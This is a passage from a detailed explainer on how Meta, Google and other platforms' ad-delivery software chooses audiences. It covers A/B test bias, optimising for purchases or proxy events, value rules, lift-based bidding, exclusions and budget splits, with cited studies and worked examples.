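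This answer is useful to the landscaper who plans to keep advertising on Meta with the same settings and budget, but not to the City of Detroit, which wanted to apply its results to posters. Braun and Schwartz also complain that platforms describe these tests with words such as "experiment" and "randomized", which could lead advertisers to expect a fair comparison of the ads themselves.

The reply has a further weakness for advertisers who want to increase sales. An A/B test predicts the number of credited sales, and Burtch and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show which ad has the larger incremental effect. The winning ad could perform exactly as predicted and still cause fewer sales than the losing ad would have.

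### Settings that reduce divergent delivery

Burtch and colleagues also looked for settings that would make the audiences more alike. They first selected tests in which both ads had the same objective, and then narrowed these to tests that also had the same target audience, budget and bidding method. The table gives the share of standardised differences above 0.2:

| Campaign objective | Same objective | Same objective, target audience, budget and bidding |
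|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Conversions | 16.8% | 14.4% |
| Leads | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| Engagement | 24.5% | 27.6% |
| Traffic | 26.3% | 28.8% |

Matching the settings helped most in awareness campaigns, where the software does not look for people likely to click or buy, and helped a little in conversion campaigns. In campaigns for leads, engagement or website traffic, the audiences differed at least as much as before. An advertiser therefore cannot fix an A/B test for clicks by giving both ads the same settings.

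The researchers then narrowed the awareness campaigns to those that used a single still image per ad and showed it to each person about once. Only three tests qualified, and none of their differences exceeded 0.2. Among 17 older tests that met the same conditions, about 3% of the differences did. One of the researchers had also run a five-ad test with these settings, limiting each person to one impression a week and placing the ads only in Facebook's news feed. It delivered more than 1.8 million impressions, and none of the differences in the sample the researchers checked exceeded 0.2.

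These results are encouraging, but they come from only 21 tests. Most pairs of job ads that Imana and colleagues ran for reach in 2021 still reached audiences that differed significantly by sex, which is another reason for caution. But some of those gaps may have been 0.2 or less, and Facebook's system may have changed since then.

The campaign settings also change what the test measures. An awareness campaign reaches people the software has not picked as likely buyers, so it compares two messages more fairly but predicts less accurately how each ad would do in a sales campaign.

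Advertisers can check only age and gender themselves. Burtch and colleagues advise them to calculate a *t*-statistic for each, which is the difference between the two audiences divided by its standard error (a measure of random error). In the awareness campaigns, hidden traits tended to differ more than chance would explain when any *t*-statistic exceeded 1.5. Lower values are reassuring but do not guarantee that the audiences are alike.

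## Correcting the system with better feedback

Advertisers can't edit a platform's software, but they can change which events it counts and how much each event is worth. Meta's auction multiplies the bid by the estimated action rate and then adds ad quality. The main corrections work on the first two terms:

| Correction | What changes in the auction |
|---|---|
| A different campaign objective | The estimated action rate predicts purchases, for example, instead of clicks |
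| Reports of later outcomes | The estimated action rate predicts a later event, such as an enquiry the sales team judges serious |
| Different values for different conversions | The bid rises with the predicted value of the sale |
| Value rules | The bid rises or falls by a set percentage for a chosen group |
| Optimisation for incremental effect | The increase in the chance of a sale replaces the chance of a sale |

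This is a simplified account, because the platforms do not publish their full formulas.

### Purchases instead of clicks

If the shop chooses purchases as its objective, Meta trains a model to predict who will buy, using the sales reported by a pixel, a piece of code on the shop's website. Facebook introduced this kind of optimisation for app events in 2016 and for purchase value in 2017, according to Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding conversion optimization in digital advertising*.

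The dancewear shop spends $200 on ads for each sale to a man and $40 for each sale to a woman. Once the software has learned this difference under the new objective, it shows the ads to women instead of men, and $1,000 brings 25 sales instead of 5.

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, compared optimising for purchases with optimising for clicks on live Meta campaigns for a week in autumn 2021. All the campaigns were already optimising for purchases. The researchers kept that goal for 5% of each campaign's target audience and budget. For another 5%, the software showed the ads to people who seemed likely to click. The researchers withheld the ads from a random tenth of the people in each part, so every campaign had two lift tests, one for each goal.

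In the main sample of 70,909 campaigns, the median cost of an incremental customer was $38.16 when the software optimised for purchases. Optimising for clicks brought in 6.2 fewer incremental customers per $1,000 at the median, which would raise the median campaign's cost by 31%, to $49.93. The advantage was still present in a one-week snapshot of purchases six months later, when the equivalent costs were $112.69 for purchase optimisation and $154.77 for click optimisation.

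About 10% of campaigns would have done better if optimised for clicks rather than purchases. Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest that optimising for purchases may have directed ads to people who were going to buy anyway, while optimising for clicks reached a broader audience.

The 31% figure may overstate the advantage of optimising for purchases. To enter the main sample, a campaign needed at least three recorded purchases in the part that optimised for purchases. Many of the tests were tiny, so some campaigns would have met this threshold by luck, and the part that optimised for clicks had no such threshold. In a larger sample of 150,757 campaigns without this rule, the cost rose by 24%, from $74.13 to $92.23. The increase falls to 18% if campaigns with no recorded purchases are also included and their ads are assumed to have had no effect under either objective. Two of the four researchers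 worked for Meta at the time.

The test also measures what happens when one advertiser changes its objective. If every dancewear shop started bidding for likely buyers, the price of reaching those people would presumably rise.

### When purchases are too rare

The software needs more data to pursue the dancewear shop's new objective. The $1,000 spent on men produced only five sales and no data on women. Even the estimate for men is rough, since five sales are consistent with a true cost per sale of anything from about $86 to $620. The software may be able to make up for the missing data on women with data from other shops. Otherwise it has to show the ad to some women. That would be cheap in this case, because $200 spent on women would produce about five sales, as many as the $1,000 spent on men.

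According to Meta's *Understanding and optimizing your ad campaign*, updated in April 2026, each ad set (a group of ads with the same settings) needs at least 50 events in seven days for stable learning. The dancewear shop would pay $10,000 for 50 purchases while its ads go to men and $2,000 once they go to women. Fifty clicks from men would cost $50. Significant edits can restart the learning period, so Meta recommends making several changes at once and combining ad sets with similar audiences.

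Google's minimums vary by product:

- Shopping campaigns need at least 15 conversions in the last 30 days before they can bid towards a target return on ad spending, according to Google's *Set up Target ROAS bidding for Shopping campaigns*.
- Demand Gen campaigns, which run on YouTube, Discover and Gmail, can qualify for bidding by value with 50 conversions in 35 days, including 10 in the last seven, according to PPC Land's *Google clarifies value based bidding requirements for Demand Gen campaigns*. The shop must have reported a value for each one.

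Search Engine Land recommends about 50 conversions in 30 days for a target return. It notes that the software can learn from fewer, but more slowly.

Optimising for purchases can work better than optimising for clicks even below Meta's threshold of 50 purchases a week. In the 2021 experiment, 63% of campaigns were on course to fall short of that threshold, yet purchases still beat clicks at the median in an analysis that included many of them. Reaching the threshold also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for everyone. If 48 of a shop's 50 purchases come from men, the software will have learned little about which women are likely to buy.

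### Choosing an event between a click and a sale

An advertiser with few sales can have the system optimise for a more frequent event. Portent's agency guide, *Everything You Need to Know About Facebook's Learning Phase*, suggests trying another event when purchases fall below 50 a week. The idea predates today's automated campaigns. In *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising: Forget the Click, but There Are Good Proxies*, Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues ran dozens of experiments to compare possible stand-ins for purchases, because purchases were often too rare to use. They concluded that clicks were a poor stand-in but that good ones existed.

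A proxy can be good for this purpose even if most of the people who supply it never buy. For each group,

cost of a sale = cost of the proxy event ÷ share of those events that lead to a sale

A proxy therefore steers the software to the right group as long as differences in the share do not outweigh differences in the cost. Suppose that 10% of the women who click on the dancewear ad put something in their shopping basket, compared with 2% of the men:

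| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a click | $2 | $1 |
| Cost of an addition to the basket | $20 | $50 |
| Share of additions that lead to a sale | 50% | 25% |
| Cost of a sale | $40 | $200 |

The software would choose women whether it counted sales or additions to the basket. It would learn faster from additions, because $1,000 spent on men brings 20 additions but only 5 sales.

But the proxy fails if men often fill baskets without buying. If 6% of the men who click did this, each addition from men would cost only $16.67, and the software would go back to showing them the ad. If its records identify the groups, the shop can check for this by comparing the share of additions that lead to sales in each group. When the shares are similar, the group with the cheapest additions also has the cheapest sales.

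### Reporting what happens after the first sale or enquiry

A purchase or enquiry may also be a poor proxy for what the advertiser wants. In *Ask These Questions Before Using Value Rules*, the advertising consultant Jon Loomer (2026) describes from experience a common problem with campaigns that ask Meta for leads, the contact details of possible customers. Much of the budget can go to people over 65 because their leads are cheap, although few of them become paying customers. Loomer gives no figures for how common this is.

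One solution is to tell the platform which leads turned out well. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* describes a direct link between Meta and the customer databases where companies keep these records. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, Meta can also optimise for events that the advertiser defines, such as a first purchase or the purchase of several related products. A shop with many cancelled orders could define an event that occurs only when the return period ends.

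Most published results for this correction come from platform case studies. According to PPC Land's *Meta tests profit based ROAS optimization for advertisers*, Meta reported that the beauty brand Laura Geller recorded a 46% higher return when it optimised for the value of first-time purchases than in its usual campaigns for new customers. Meta chose to publicise this one brand, and the figure is a recorded return, not an incremental effect.

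Feedback from later outcomes also reaches the software slowly. Google says the software may need one or two conversion cycles to reach a target after an advertiser changes it. A conversion cycle is the usual time between a click and a conversion. If most customers take a week to buy, the wait is one or two weeks, but a shop that wants customers who return each September would have to wait a year. Chen treats bidding for later events, such as whether a customer keeps using a service, as a separate problem from bidding for the first conversion.

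Delay can distort the comparison between groups as well as slow it down. Suppose that men who buy from the dancewear shop do so immediately, while four-fifths of the women who buy wait more than a week. After a week, the ads appear to cost $200 per sale for both men and women, although the true cost for women is $40. Predicting each customer's eventual value from early behaviour, which Meta also supports, avoids the wait. But the prediction is a proxy too, and the shop will not know whether it was right until the later purchases are made.

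### Missing purchases

Privacy restrictions can have the same effect as delay, except that the missing sales are never reported. Wernerfelt and colleagues could not see purchases in physical shops or by people who had opted out of tracking, for example under Apple's 2021 restrictions, so their estimates probably understate what the ads achieved.

If the same share of sales is missing from every group, the groups stay in the same order, but the software has fewer sales to learn from. Uneven losses are worse. If the dancewear shop recorded every purchase by men but only one in five by women, women would again seem no cheaper per sale than men. The software might then send the ad to the wrong group even though the shop had chosen the right objective.

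After Apple's change, Meta and TikTok both launched shops inside their apps. The platforms can record purchases there without tracking users on other websites. Wernerfelt and colleagues mention these shops as a workaround but did not test them.

### Giving sales different values

Counting purchases treats a $10 hair ribbon and a $90 costume as equal successes. With value-based bidding, the software instead considers

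expected value = chance of a sale × predicted value of the sale

Each time someone searches for what the advertiser sells, Google predicts whether the search will lead to a valuable sale, according to Google's *About Target ROAS bidding*. It bids low when such a sale seems unlikely.

The choice of value matters as much as the choice of event. Suppose one parent has a 2% chance of buying a $30 leotard, on which the shop makes $15, and another has a 1% chance of buying a $90 costume, on which it makes $20. Both cost the same to reach. A system that maximises revenue would favour the second parent, whose expected revenue is $0.90 compared with $0.60 for the first. But the first parent brings the shop more expected profit before advertising costs, $0.30 compared with $0.20.

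| What the software maximises | Leotard buyer | Costume buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sales | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Revenue | $0.60 | $0.90 |
| Profit before advertising | $0.30 | $0.20 |

The software would choose the costume buyer if it maximised revenue, but the leotard buyer if it maximised profit or the number of sales. Meta can now optimise for profit, but only if the advertiser shares its profit margin on each item, which AdExchanger notes is sensitive business information.

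Any error in those margins distorts the bids. If the shop doesn't account for customers returning half the costumes it sells, the software will overpay for costume buyers, and Meta's reports will show a healthy profit because they use the same wrong figure.

A limit on the cost per sale can also undo some of the correction. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation*, a paper from the Chinese retailer Alibaba, give a formula for the best bid under several limits. With one limit, it is

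bid = *a* × value of the impression + *b* × *C* × predicted conversions

Here *C* is the highest average cost per conversion the advertiser will accept, and the software adjusts *a* and *b* to stay within the budget and this limit. The second part rewards any conversion, whatever its value. When the limit is tight, the software therefore tends to favour cheap sales again, because each one lowers the average cost.

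The evidence for value-based bidding is weaker than the evidence for choosing purchases over clicks. BestMediaInfo's *Meta introduces advanced conversion tools for advertisers* reports that, in Meta's internal tests, maximising the value of conversions instead of their number raised the recorded return by 12% on average. But software set to maximise recorded value should raise it somewhat, even if the extra sales would have happened without the ads.

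In *Set up Conversion Lift based on users*, Google reports that campaigns with automated bidding for conversions or conversion value tend to have more incremental effect than campaigns with manual bidding for clicks. But this is not a fair comparison, because advertisers choose how to bid, and those who choose automated bidding may also have better ads or products.

### How value rules work

A value rule changes the bid for a whole group without waiting for the software to learn from sales. According to Meta's guide *Value Rules*, updated in April 2026, advertisers can raise bids by up to 1,000% or cut them by up to 90%. The rules can depend on age, gender, location, device, operating system, placement or where the conversion happens, such as in an app or on a phone call. Meta gives the example of a business whose male customers aged 25 to 44 are worth 60% more than average over their lifetimes,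 and whose female customers of the same age are worth 20% less. The business would raise its bids by 60% for these men and lower them by 20% for these women.

If the dancewear shop is still optimising for clicks, a rule that cuts its bids for men has to be large to make a difference. The table gives the bid per click, before any adjustment, at which the shop starts to win impressions:

| Rule | Women | Men |
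|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $1 |
| Bids for men cut by 40% | $2 | $1.67 |
| Bids for men cut by 90% | $2 | $10 |

If the shop cut its bid for men by 40%, men's clicks would still be cheaper relative to the bid, so a small campaign would reach only men. With a 90% cut, the system would buy women's clicks first. A 90% cut is also the right size because a click from a man is a tenth as likely to lead to a sale. The shop's $1,000 would then bring 500 clicks and 25 sales. The cost of a click would double to $2, but the cost of a sale would fall from $200 to $40. Meta warns that value rules may raise the overall cost per result, which is harmless here because the "result" is a click, not a sale.

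The same rule would be a mistake if the shop had already switched to purchases. The software's predictions would already reflect that fewer men buy, so the rule would count the difference twice. If the software would pay up to $40 for a sale to a woman, it would pay only up to $4 for an identical sale to a man, and the shop would lose fathers who were good customers. Loomer advises using value rules only when the advertiser knows something Meta does not, such as how much customers spend in later years, and when Meta is spending too much on the less valuable group.

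The order of the rules also matters, because Meta applies only the first one that fits a person. Suppose the shop's first rule raises bids by 20% in Pennsylvania and its second cuts bids for men by 90%. The shop's bid for a man in Pennsylvania would rise by 20%, and the cut would not apply.

A rule can also preserve an error in the data behind it. The men who saw the dancewear ad were those whose clicks were cheap, and few of them bought anything. If the shop treats them as typical of men, it will bid too little for fathers with daughters in dance classes, so it will reach few of these fathers and have little chance of discovering the mistake.

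Google's nearest equivalent, the conversion value rule, changes the value of a conversion instead of the bid. Google's bidding software takes the adjusted values into account when it maximises conversion value or aims for a target return, and returns to the ordinary values if the advertiser removes the rule, according to Google's *Impact of conversion value rules on Smart Bidding and performance*.

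### Bidding for the effect of an ad

All these corrections can still lead the software to people who would have bought without the ad. Lift-based bidding addresses this by making the bid proportional to the incremental effect:

bid = *β* × (*p₁* − *p₀*)

As before, *p₁* and *p₀* are the person's chances of buying with and without the ad, and *β* is the amount to bid for one extra sale. Xu and colleagues warn against setting *β* to the usual payment per sale. In their example, two people each cost $3.50 to reach. Setting *β* to a usual payment of $100 gives bids of $1 and $1.90, so the company reaches neither. Doubling *β* to $200 gives bids of $2 and $3.80, so the company reaches only the second person, whose behaviour the ad changes more.

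In a live test at Yahoo, one advertiser's ordinary campaign increased sales and other counted actions by 11.2% compared with showing no ads. Lift-based bidding increased them by 28.7% on the same budget, about 2.6 times as much. However, the company that bought the ad space spent more on it for each action it was credited with.

Later tests support the same conclusion. In *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2020), the lift-based software bid about a tenth as much as the ordinary software and showed each person 28% more ads. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) combined predictions of clicks with predictions of incremental effect, and had the lowest cost per incremental action in its test. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) estimates a separate effect for each characteristic of an ad, so that the software can pay more for the kinds of ad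 that change what people do.

Estimating *p₁* − *p₀* is difficult because, as with any lift test, it takes large samples. In the earlier example, past customers' purchases rose from 95 to 100 per 1,000 people. A shop would need about 28,000 people in each group for that effect to reach twice its standard error.

Meta's Incremental Attribution setting uses a model trained on other advertisers' campaigns, so an advertiser can switch it on without withholding ads from anyone. Fred Leach, a vice president at Meta, told AdExchanger that the training data came from thousands of past campaigns. A shop whose customers behave unusually may still get a poor estimate, and without a control group it cannot detect the error from its own sales.

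Meta first reported an average improvement of 20% among advertisers testing this kind of optimisation, and later a 46% increase in incremental conversions compared with ordinary campaigns. These are the company's own figures, and AdExchanger does not say whether Meta assigned the setting to campaigns at random. The setting both directs the ads and reports the number of incremental sales, so an error in the model could misdirect a campaign and also make it look successful. A lift test comparing this setting with the ordinary one would be a better check.

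### Purposes that no sale records

Better feedback would probably have helped the children's jewellery maker, but it could not have made her ads safe. Men who respond to pictures of a young girl are unlikely to buy jewellery for her age group, so software that optimised for purchases would be less likely to show them the ads. It would still show the ads to some of them if reaching them was cheap enough. If one of them bought a charm, the software would count the sale as a success and might show the ads to more people like him.

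The shop can also report the price of a sale, but it has no event to report when the wrong man looks at a child's picture. It could in principle report abusive comments as bad outcomes, and viewers' requests to see less of an ad also provide some information, but both arrive after people have seen the picture.

A value rule would not solve this either. It can cut bids for men by 90%, but a low bid sometimes wins. *Meta Removes Placement Exclusions* (Nirav R., 2026) explains that value rules have partly replaced placement exclusions. Advertisers that want to avoid certain placements therefore face the same limit. Meta directs advertisers that must comply with regulations to its audience controls instead of value rules.

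The platform scores each application separately, but for an employer that wants a balanced pool of applicants, the value of one more application from a man depends on how many women have already applied. Where the law and the platform allow it, the employer could bid more for whichever group is short of applicants, but it would have to keep adjusting the bids as applications came in.

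## Exclusions and split budgets

Better feedback changes how much a platform will bid to reach someone, but the campaign can still bid for that person. An exclusion forbids delivery to a group of people or in a place, whatever the price. The software applies it at the first step of the auction, when it collects the eligible campaigns, so it never predicts the person's response to the excluded campaign's ad or calculates a bid for it.

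OpenAI's *Set up custom audiences for your campaign*, a help page for advertisers, describes two controls. An exclusion list will "prevent campaign delivery" to the people on it, while a bid multiplier raises or lowers the most an advertiser will pay to reach the people on a list.

### Why a very low bid is not an exclusion

Suppose the dancewear shop bids $2.50 a click and uses a value rule to cut its bids for men by 90%, the most Meta allows, so that it bids 25 cents for a click from a man. Men click on 0.8% of impressions on average, so this bid is worth $2 per 1,000 impressions, well below the usual price of $8. The shop still wins the chance to show a man its ad whenever rival bids for him drop below $2 per 1,000 impressions.

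The 25-cent bid also wins impressions from the men who respond most eagerly. If the platform predicts that a man will click on 10% of the impressions he sees, the bid is worth $25 per 1,000 impressions, and the shop can reach him at the usual price. That may be fine for a shop that only wants to avoid wasting money. For the children's jewellery maker, the men with the highest predicted response could be the ones she wanted to avoid. A value rule cuts the bid for every man by the same proportion, so these men remain the easiest for her ads to reach.

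The same applies to where ads appear. PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls with bid cuts capped at 90%* (2026) gives the example of an advertiser that avoids Meta Audience Network, which shows ads in other companies' apps, because of those apps' content. The advertiser wants no impressions there, and a lower bid would only make them cheaper.

### Limits and suggestions

Advantage+ audience, Meta's automated audience selection, is on by default and treats gender as a suggestion, so entering "women" does not exclude men. Meta's developer guide, *Advantage+ Audience*, lists location, minimum age, language and custom audience exclusions as limits the software does not exceed. A custom audience is a list of people that the advertiser supplies or builds, for example from customers' email addresses or visits to its website.

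The minimum age can be no higher than 25, according to Jon Loomer. Maximum age, like gender, is only a suggestion, which Meta can ignore if it expects to get more results elsewhere. Loomer's *No Gender in Audience Controls* describes complaints from women who sell to women. Meta may show their ads to women at first, but it will show them to men too if men produce the results. Loomer expects a sales campaign to correct itself if men don't buy. He sees the main danger in campaigns that count earlier events, such as clicks, as results.

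An advertiser can make gender and age strict limits by choosing an option to "further limit the reach of your ads", or by switching to an older set-up that Meta calls original audiences. The clothing sellers who restricted their ads to women would need one of these options today. Jon Loomer considers such restrictions a last resort. His *How to Approach Meta Advertising Control* recommends first cutting bids for the unwanted gender by 50% or 90%, even for a non-profit that serves only women. This advice is reasonable when showing the ad to the wrong viewers only wastes money, but not when those viewers could harm a child pictured in the ad.

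Advertisers who are unsure whether a restriction helps can run an A/B test with and without it, as Jon Loomer's *Test Age and Gender Targeting Restrictions* suggests, but the test counts only sales credited to the ads.

### How Meta's controls changed in 2026

Meta had begun to weaken exclusions before 2026. PPC Land reports that in January 2025 Meta removed exclusions based on detailed targeting, which covers traits such as people's interests. In October 2025 Meta began to spend up to 5% of the budget of a sales or leads campaign on each placement the advertiser had excluded, unless the advertiser opted out. An advertiser with six excluded placements could therefore have up to 30% of its budget spent on them.

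In August 2026, Meta began removing placement exclusions altogether. *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 20 August that some advertisers had received a warning of the change. According to Castella Media's *Meta Is Taking Away Your Ad Placement Controls*, the notice also covered exclusions of platforms, devices and operating systems. Days later the control had disappeared from some accounts, although Meta's help pages still described it.

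Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta offers updated ad placement control guidance* that, by 12 October, Meta had removed the control from campaigns for engagement, leads, app promotion and sales. Campaigns for awareness and traffic still had it. In campaigns that lost the control, advertisers can still use a value rule to lower their bids for a placement.

Meta's October guidance suggests customising the pictures and videos for each placement. This could keep a particular picture out of a placement, but not the ad itself. The jewellery maker could use photographs of the charm alone in some placements and of the child in others, though this would help only if the unwanted viewers used some placements more than others.

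Advertisers can still use block lists, which prevent delivery to named publishers on certain placements. PPC Land notes that the lists apply to a whole advertising account, so an agency that runs several clients' campaigns from one account cannot use them for just one client. Meta warns that it "can't guarantee that all content and publishers will be compliant" with an advertiser's standards.

Meta supports automatic placement by citing an experiment in which automatic placement lowered the average cost per action by 11.7% compared with manual placement. Meta has not published the experiment's size or dates. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show that automatic placement serves advertisers better, because the counted action may be a poor proxy for what the advertiser wants.

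Meta has also added a firmer control, a type of customer list that advertisers can use only to exclude people (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds dedicated ad exclusion audiences*). Meta suggests these lists for people who have opted out of a company's products and people whom the company has "a legal or regulatory obligation not to target". Advertisers could already exclude people on an ordinary customer list, but someone could also select that list as a target by mistake. An exclusion-only list prevents that mistake, and the advertiser cannot later convert it into a targeting list, according to EMARKETER's *Meta helps brands curb wasted ad spend with exclusion-only custom audiences*.

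The setting that lets a shop choose an age range and gender for each ad is harder to classify. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log for developers, dates it to 19 October and calls it creative audience pairing. Advertisers can make this choice for a whole ad or for a single image or video, and the choice for the image or video takes priority.

Rijo (2026), in *Meta's per-creative audiences force ad sets to stay open to all genders*, reports that an ad set using this feature must include all genders and everyone from 25 or younger up to 65. Meta describes the audience chosen for each picture as the one it is "best suited for", and has not said whether the picture can also be shown to people outside that audience. A shop therefore cannot yet rely on this setting to keep photographs of child models away from men.

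The table shows how the main controls stood in late 2026:

| Control | Effect on delivery |
|---|---|
| Location, language and minimum age | Forbids |
| Customer-list exclusion, including exclusion-only lists | Forbids, for customers whom Meta can match to an account |
| Age and gender, with the option to limit reach | Forbids |
| Block list | Forbids, for named publishers on certain placements |
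| Placement exclusion | Forbids, but only awareness and traffic campaigns still have it |
| Value rule | Discourages, with a bid cut of up to 90% |
| Gender or maximum age as a suggestion | Guides delivery, but Meta may go beyond it |
| Age and gender for an individual ad | Not yet clear |

### What an exclusion costs

An exclusion by gender applies to everyone of that gender, including likely buyers. In the dancewear example, 0.5% of men's clicks lead to a sale. Suppose that one in ten of the men who click is a dancer's father, and that these fathers make all the men's purchases. Then 5% of fathers' clicks lead to a sale, the same rate as for women, but each click costs $1 instead of $2. The shop therefore spends $20 on clicks for each sale to a father, half as much as for a sale to a woman.

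By excluding men, the shop would give up its cheapest customers. Software that optimised for purchases might find the fathers if their past behaviour set them apart from other men. An exclusion makes more sense if the software cannot distinguish the fathers from other men, or if showing the ad to the wrong man does harm that no sale can offset.

Exclusions also tend to raise prices. A campaign buys the cheapest clicks first, so when an exclusion removes some of them, the same budget has to buy more expensive ones. Jon Loomer's *Get Your Exclusions Right* warns against excluding too many people for this reason, but recommends excluding past buyers of a product that people buy only once.

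Exclusion lists are usually incomplete. Jon Loomer's *3 Holes in Existing Customers Exclusion for Meta Ads* explains that Meta has to match each customer on the list to an account, which fails if someone gave the shop a work email address and Facebook a personal one. Lists built from website visits miss people who have opted out of tracking. Loomer advises combining several lists.

Suppose a shop tries to exclude 10,000 past customers, but Meta can match only 7,000 of them. The other 3,000 can still see the ads. Software that maximises recorded sales tends to show ads to past customers, so the shop could still spend a large share of its budget on these 3,000, more than their number suggests.

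Small advertisers may be unable to use lists because OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users in each, more customers than many local shops have.

Excluding people by gender also depends on the platform's labels. Google labels each user male, female or unknown, and a campaign restricted to women leaves out everyone in the unknown group. Corpus and Koenecke cite research suggesting that people in this group are more likely to be non-binary or to have low incomes, since people with low incomes leave fewer traces online. A public service may particularly want to reach them. An advertiser can keep them in the audience by excluding only men. Labels can also be wrong, and outside studies disagree about how often, because platforms do not publish how accurate the labels are.

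A cap on bids can exclude people even when no rule explicitly excludes them. Corpus and Koenecke note that Google gives free advertising to non-profits but caps their bids at $2 a click. In the dancewear example, a shop has to bid more than $2 to reach any women, so under the same cap its ads would reach none. Corpus and Koenecke recommend that platforms drop such caps for public-interest ads.

### How a budget split works

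An advertiser can also use exclusions to make sure that a group sees an ad. In a budget split, it replaces one campaign with several, restricts each to one group and gives each its own budget. The software still looks for the cheapest results within each campaign, but it cannot move money from one group to another. The steps are:

1. The advertiser decides what share of impressions each group should receive, for example its share of the local population, and compares this with the existing campaign.
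2. It copies the campaign once for each group and restricts each copy to that group.
3. It divides the budget in proportion to the desired shares.
4. Once delivery has settled, it compares the cost of impressions in each campaign and moves money towards the more expensive groups.
5. It repeats the comparison from time to time, because prices change.

If *s* is a group's desired share of impressions and *c* is the cost of 1,000 impressions for that group, then

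group's share of the budget = (*s* × *c*) ÷ (sum of *s* × *c* over all groups)

Suppose the dancewear shop wanted to show its ad equally often to men and women. If it spent $500 on each, it would buy 62,500 impressions among men at $8 per 1,000 and 25,000 among women at $20, so the audience would still be 71% male. The formula gives women 71% of the budget. Spending $714 on women and $286 on men buys about 35,700 impressions for each. These bring around 640 clicks, more than a third fewer than the 1,000 the shop would get if the software spent all the money on men.

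On Meta, splitting a budget by gender works only if the gender restriction is binding. If "women" is only a suggestion, Meta can spend the women's campaign budget on men. The new age and gender setting for individual ads would not replace a split, because the ads share one ad set and no money is reserved for each gender. A campaign with separate budgets also loses its Advantage+ status.

Splitting becomes impractical with many groups. Two sexes, four racial groups and six age bands would require 48 campaigns. If each needed the 50 results a week that Meta recommends for stable learning, the advertiser would need 2,400 results a week.

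### A state agency's test on Google Search

The state agency wanted its small-business ads to reach men and women equally so that it would not widen the gender gap in business ownership. Women owned only 39% of American businesses in 2023, according to census figures cited by Corpus and Koenecke. The agency's click-maximising campaign leaned consistently towards men over 31 weeks in 2024. The share of men in the conversion-maximising campaign fluctuated, with no consistent lean.

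Corpus and Koenecke designed a split that would also reach people whose gender Google had not inferred. Google does not let advertisers target this group alone, but does let them combine it with men or women. The researchers therefore alternated between two pairs of campaigns:

- one campaign for women, and one for men and people of unknown gender
- one campaign for men, and one for women and people of unknown gender

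Only one pair ran at a time, so the agency would not bid against itself. The researchers varied the days and hours of each pair over six weeks in January and February 2025. They gave half the budget to each gender's campaigns and used the same design for both of the agency's bidding methods.

The table shows men's share of the total for men and women, leaving out people of unknown gender:

| | Original campaign | One gender plus unknown | One gender only |
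|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising clicks: spending | 56.3% | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximising clicks: impressions | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Maximising conversions: impressions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

In the click-maximising campaigns, restricting each campaign to one gender removed a little over half of the skew in impressions. Spending was almost exactly equal, but women cost about 10% more to reach. The agency could have balanced the impressions by spending roughly 52% of the money on women, or $34 of a $65 daily budget.

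The agency could not have worked this out from its original campaign, where men accounted for a slightly larger share of spending than of impressions, so women were, if anything, slightly cheaper to reach. In that campaign, the software could skip women's impressions that didn't suit its goal. Once it had to spend half the money on women, it may have had to buy more expensive impressions. Dividing the budget using the old prices would have moved money in the wrong direction, so the fourth step of a split uses prices from the new campaigns.

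The original conversion-maximising campaign was close to balanced, with men's share 1.4 percentage points below half. Using separate campaigns for men and women made the imbalance worse, raising men's share to 2.6 points above half. Corpus and Koenecke again suggest that equal spending bought more impressions among men because impressions among women cost more.

The campaigns that included people of unknown gender had less effect. The evidence that they reduced skew is weak, although Corpus and Koenecke describe them as a useful middle ground. In the click-maximising campaigns, the 99% confidence interval for men's share of impressions ran from 53.3% to 56.1%, which includes the original 55.0%. At the original campaign's scale, the estimated change would mean about 400 more women seeing the ad, compared with more than 4,000 when each campaign targeted only one gender. In the conversion-maximising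 campaigns, the result was consistent with both perfect balance and no change.

Some users' gender is unknown, which adds some uncertainty. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several possible mixes of men and women among these users. Under most of them, the split that included these users was still closer to balance than the original campaign. The simulated skew towards men grew when they assumed that 58% of these users were men.

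The split also raised costs. The price of 1,000 impressions was lowest in the original campaigns, higher when each campaign combined one gender with people of unknown gender, and highest when each targeted one gender only. Corpus and Koenecke call the increase over the original campaigns substantial. Including people of unknown gender let them see the ads and cost less than targeting one gender only, but it gave the agency less control over the balance between men and women.

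The original campaigns ran from April to November and the split campaigns in January and February, so seasonal changes in prices or searches could explain some of the differences in their results. New campaigns also tend to perform erratically while the software learns, and six weeks left little time for performance to settle. Alternating the original campaigns with the split ones would have given a fairer comparison.

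Advertisers also need good records to manage a split. The agency's marketing contractor owned the data on its ads and kept no documentation, so the agency had to request figures case by case. It has since drawn up a standard format for the data it will require from future contractors.

### Four campaigns for $20 on Meta

In their 2025 study, Imana and colleagues tested a simpler split on Meta, dividing a $20 budget equally among four campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared these with a single $20 campaign to which Meta applied its Variance Reduction System (VRS). All the campaigns were set to optimise for clicks and ran for 24 hours.

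The researchers used six ads, for a hair product, golf, two education providers, insurance and financial services. They drew the target audiences from North Carolina's voter records and ran the test on three separate groups of people. Measuring race and gender separately gave 36 comparisons.

In the great majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more Black users, more white users, more women and more men than the VRS campaign did for the same money, so they cost less per person reached.

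This result is compatible with the finding that splitting raised costs on Google, because the two studies used different baselines. Corpus and Koenecke compared their split with an ordinary campaign, while Imana and colleagues compared theirs with a campaign that Meta was already correcting. A split can cost more than an uncorrected campaign but less than one corrected by VRS.

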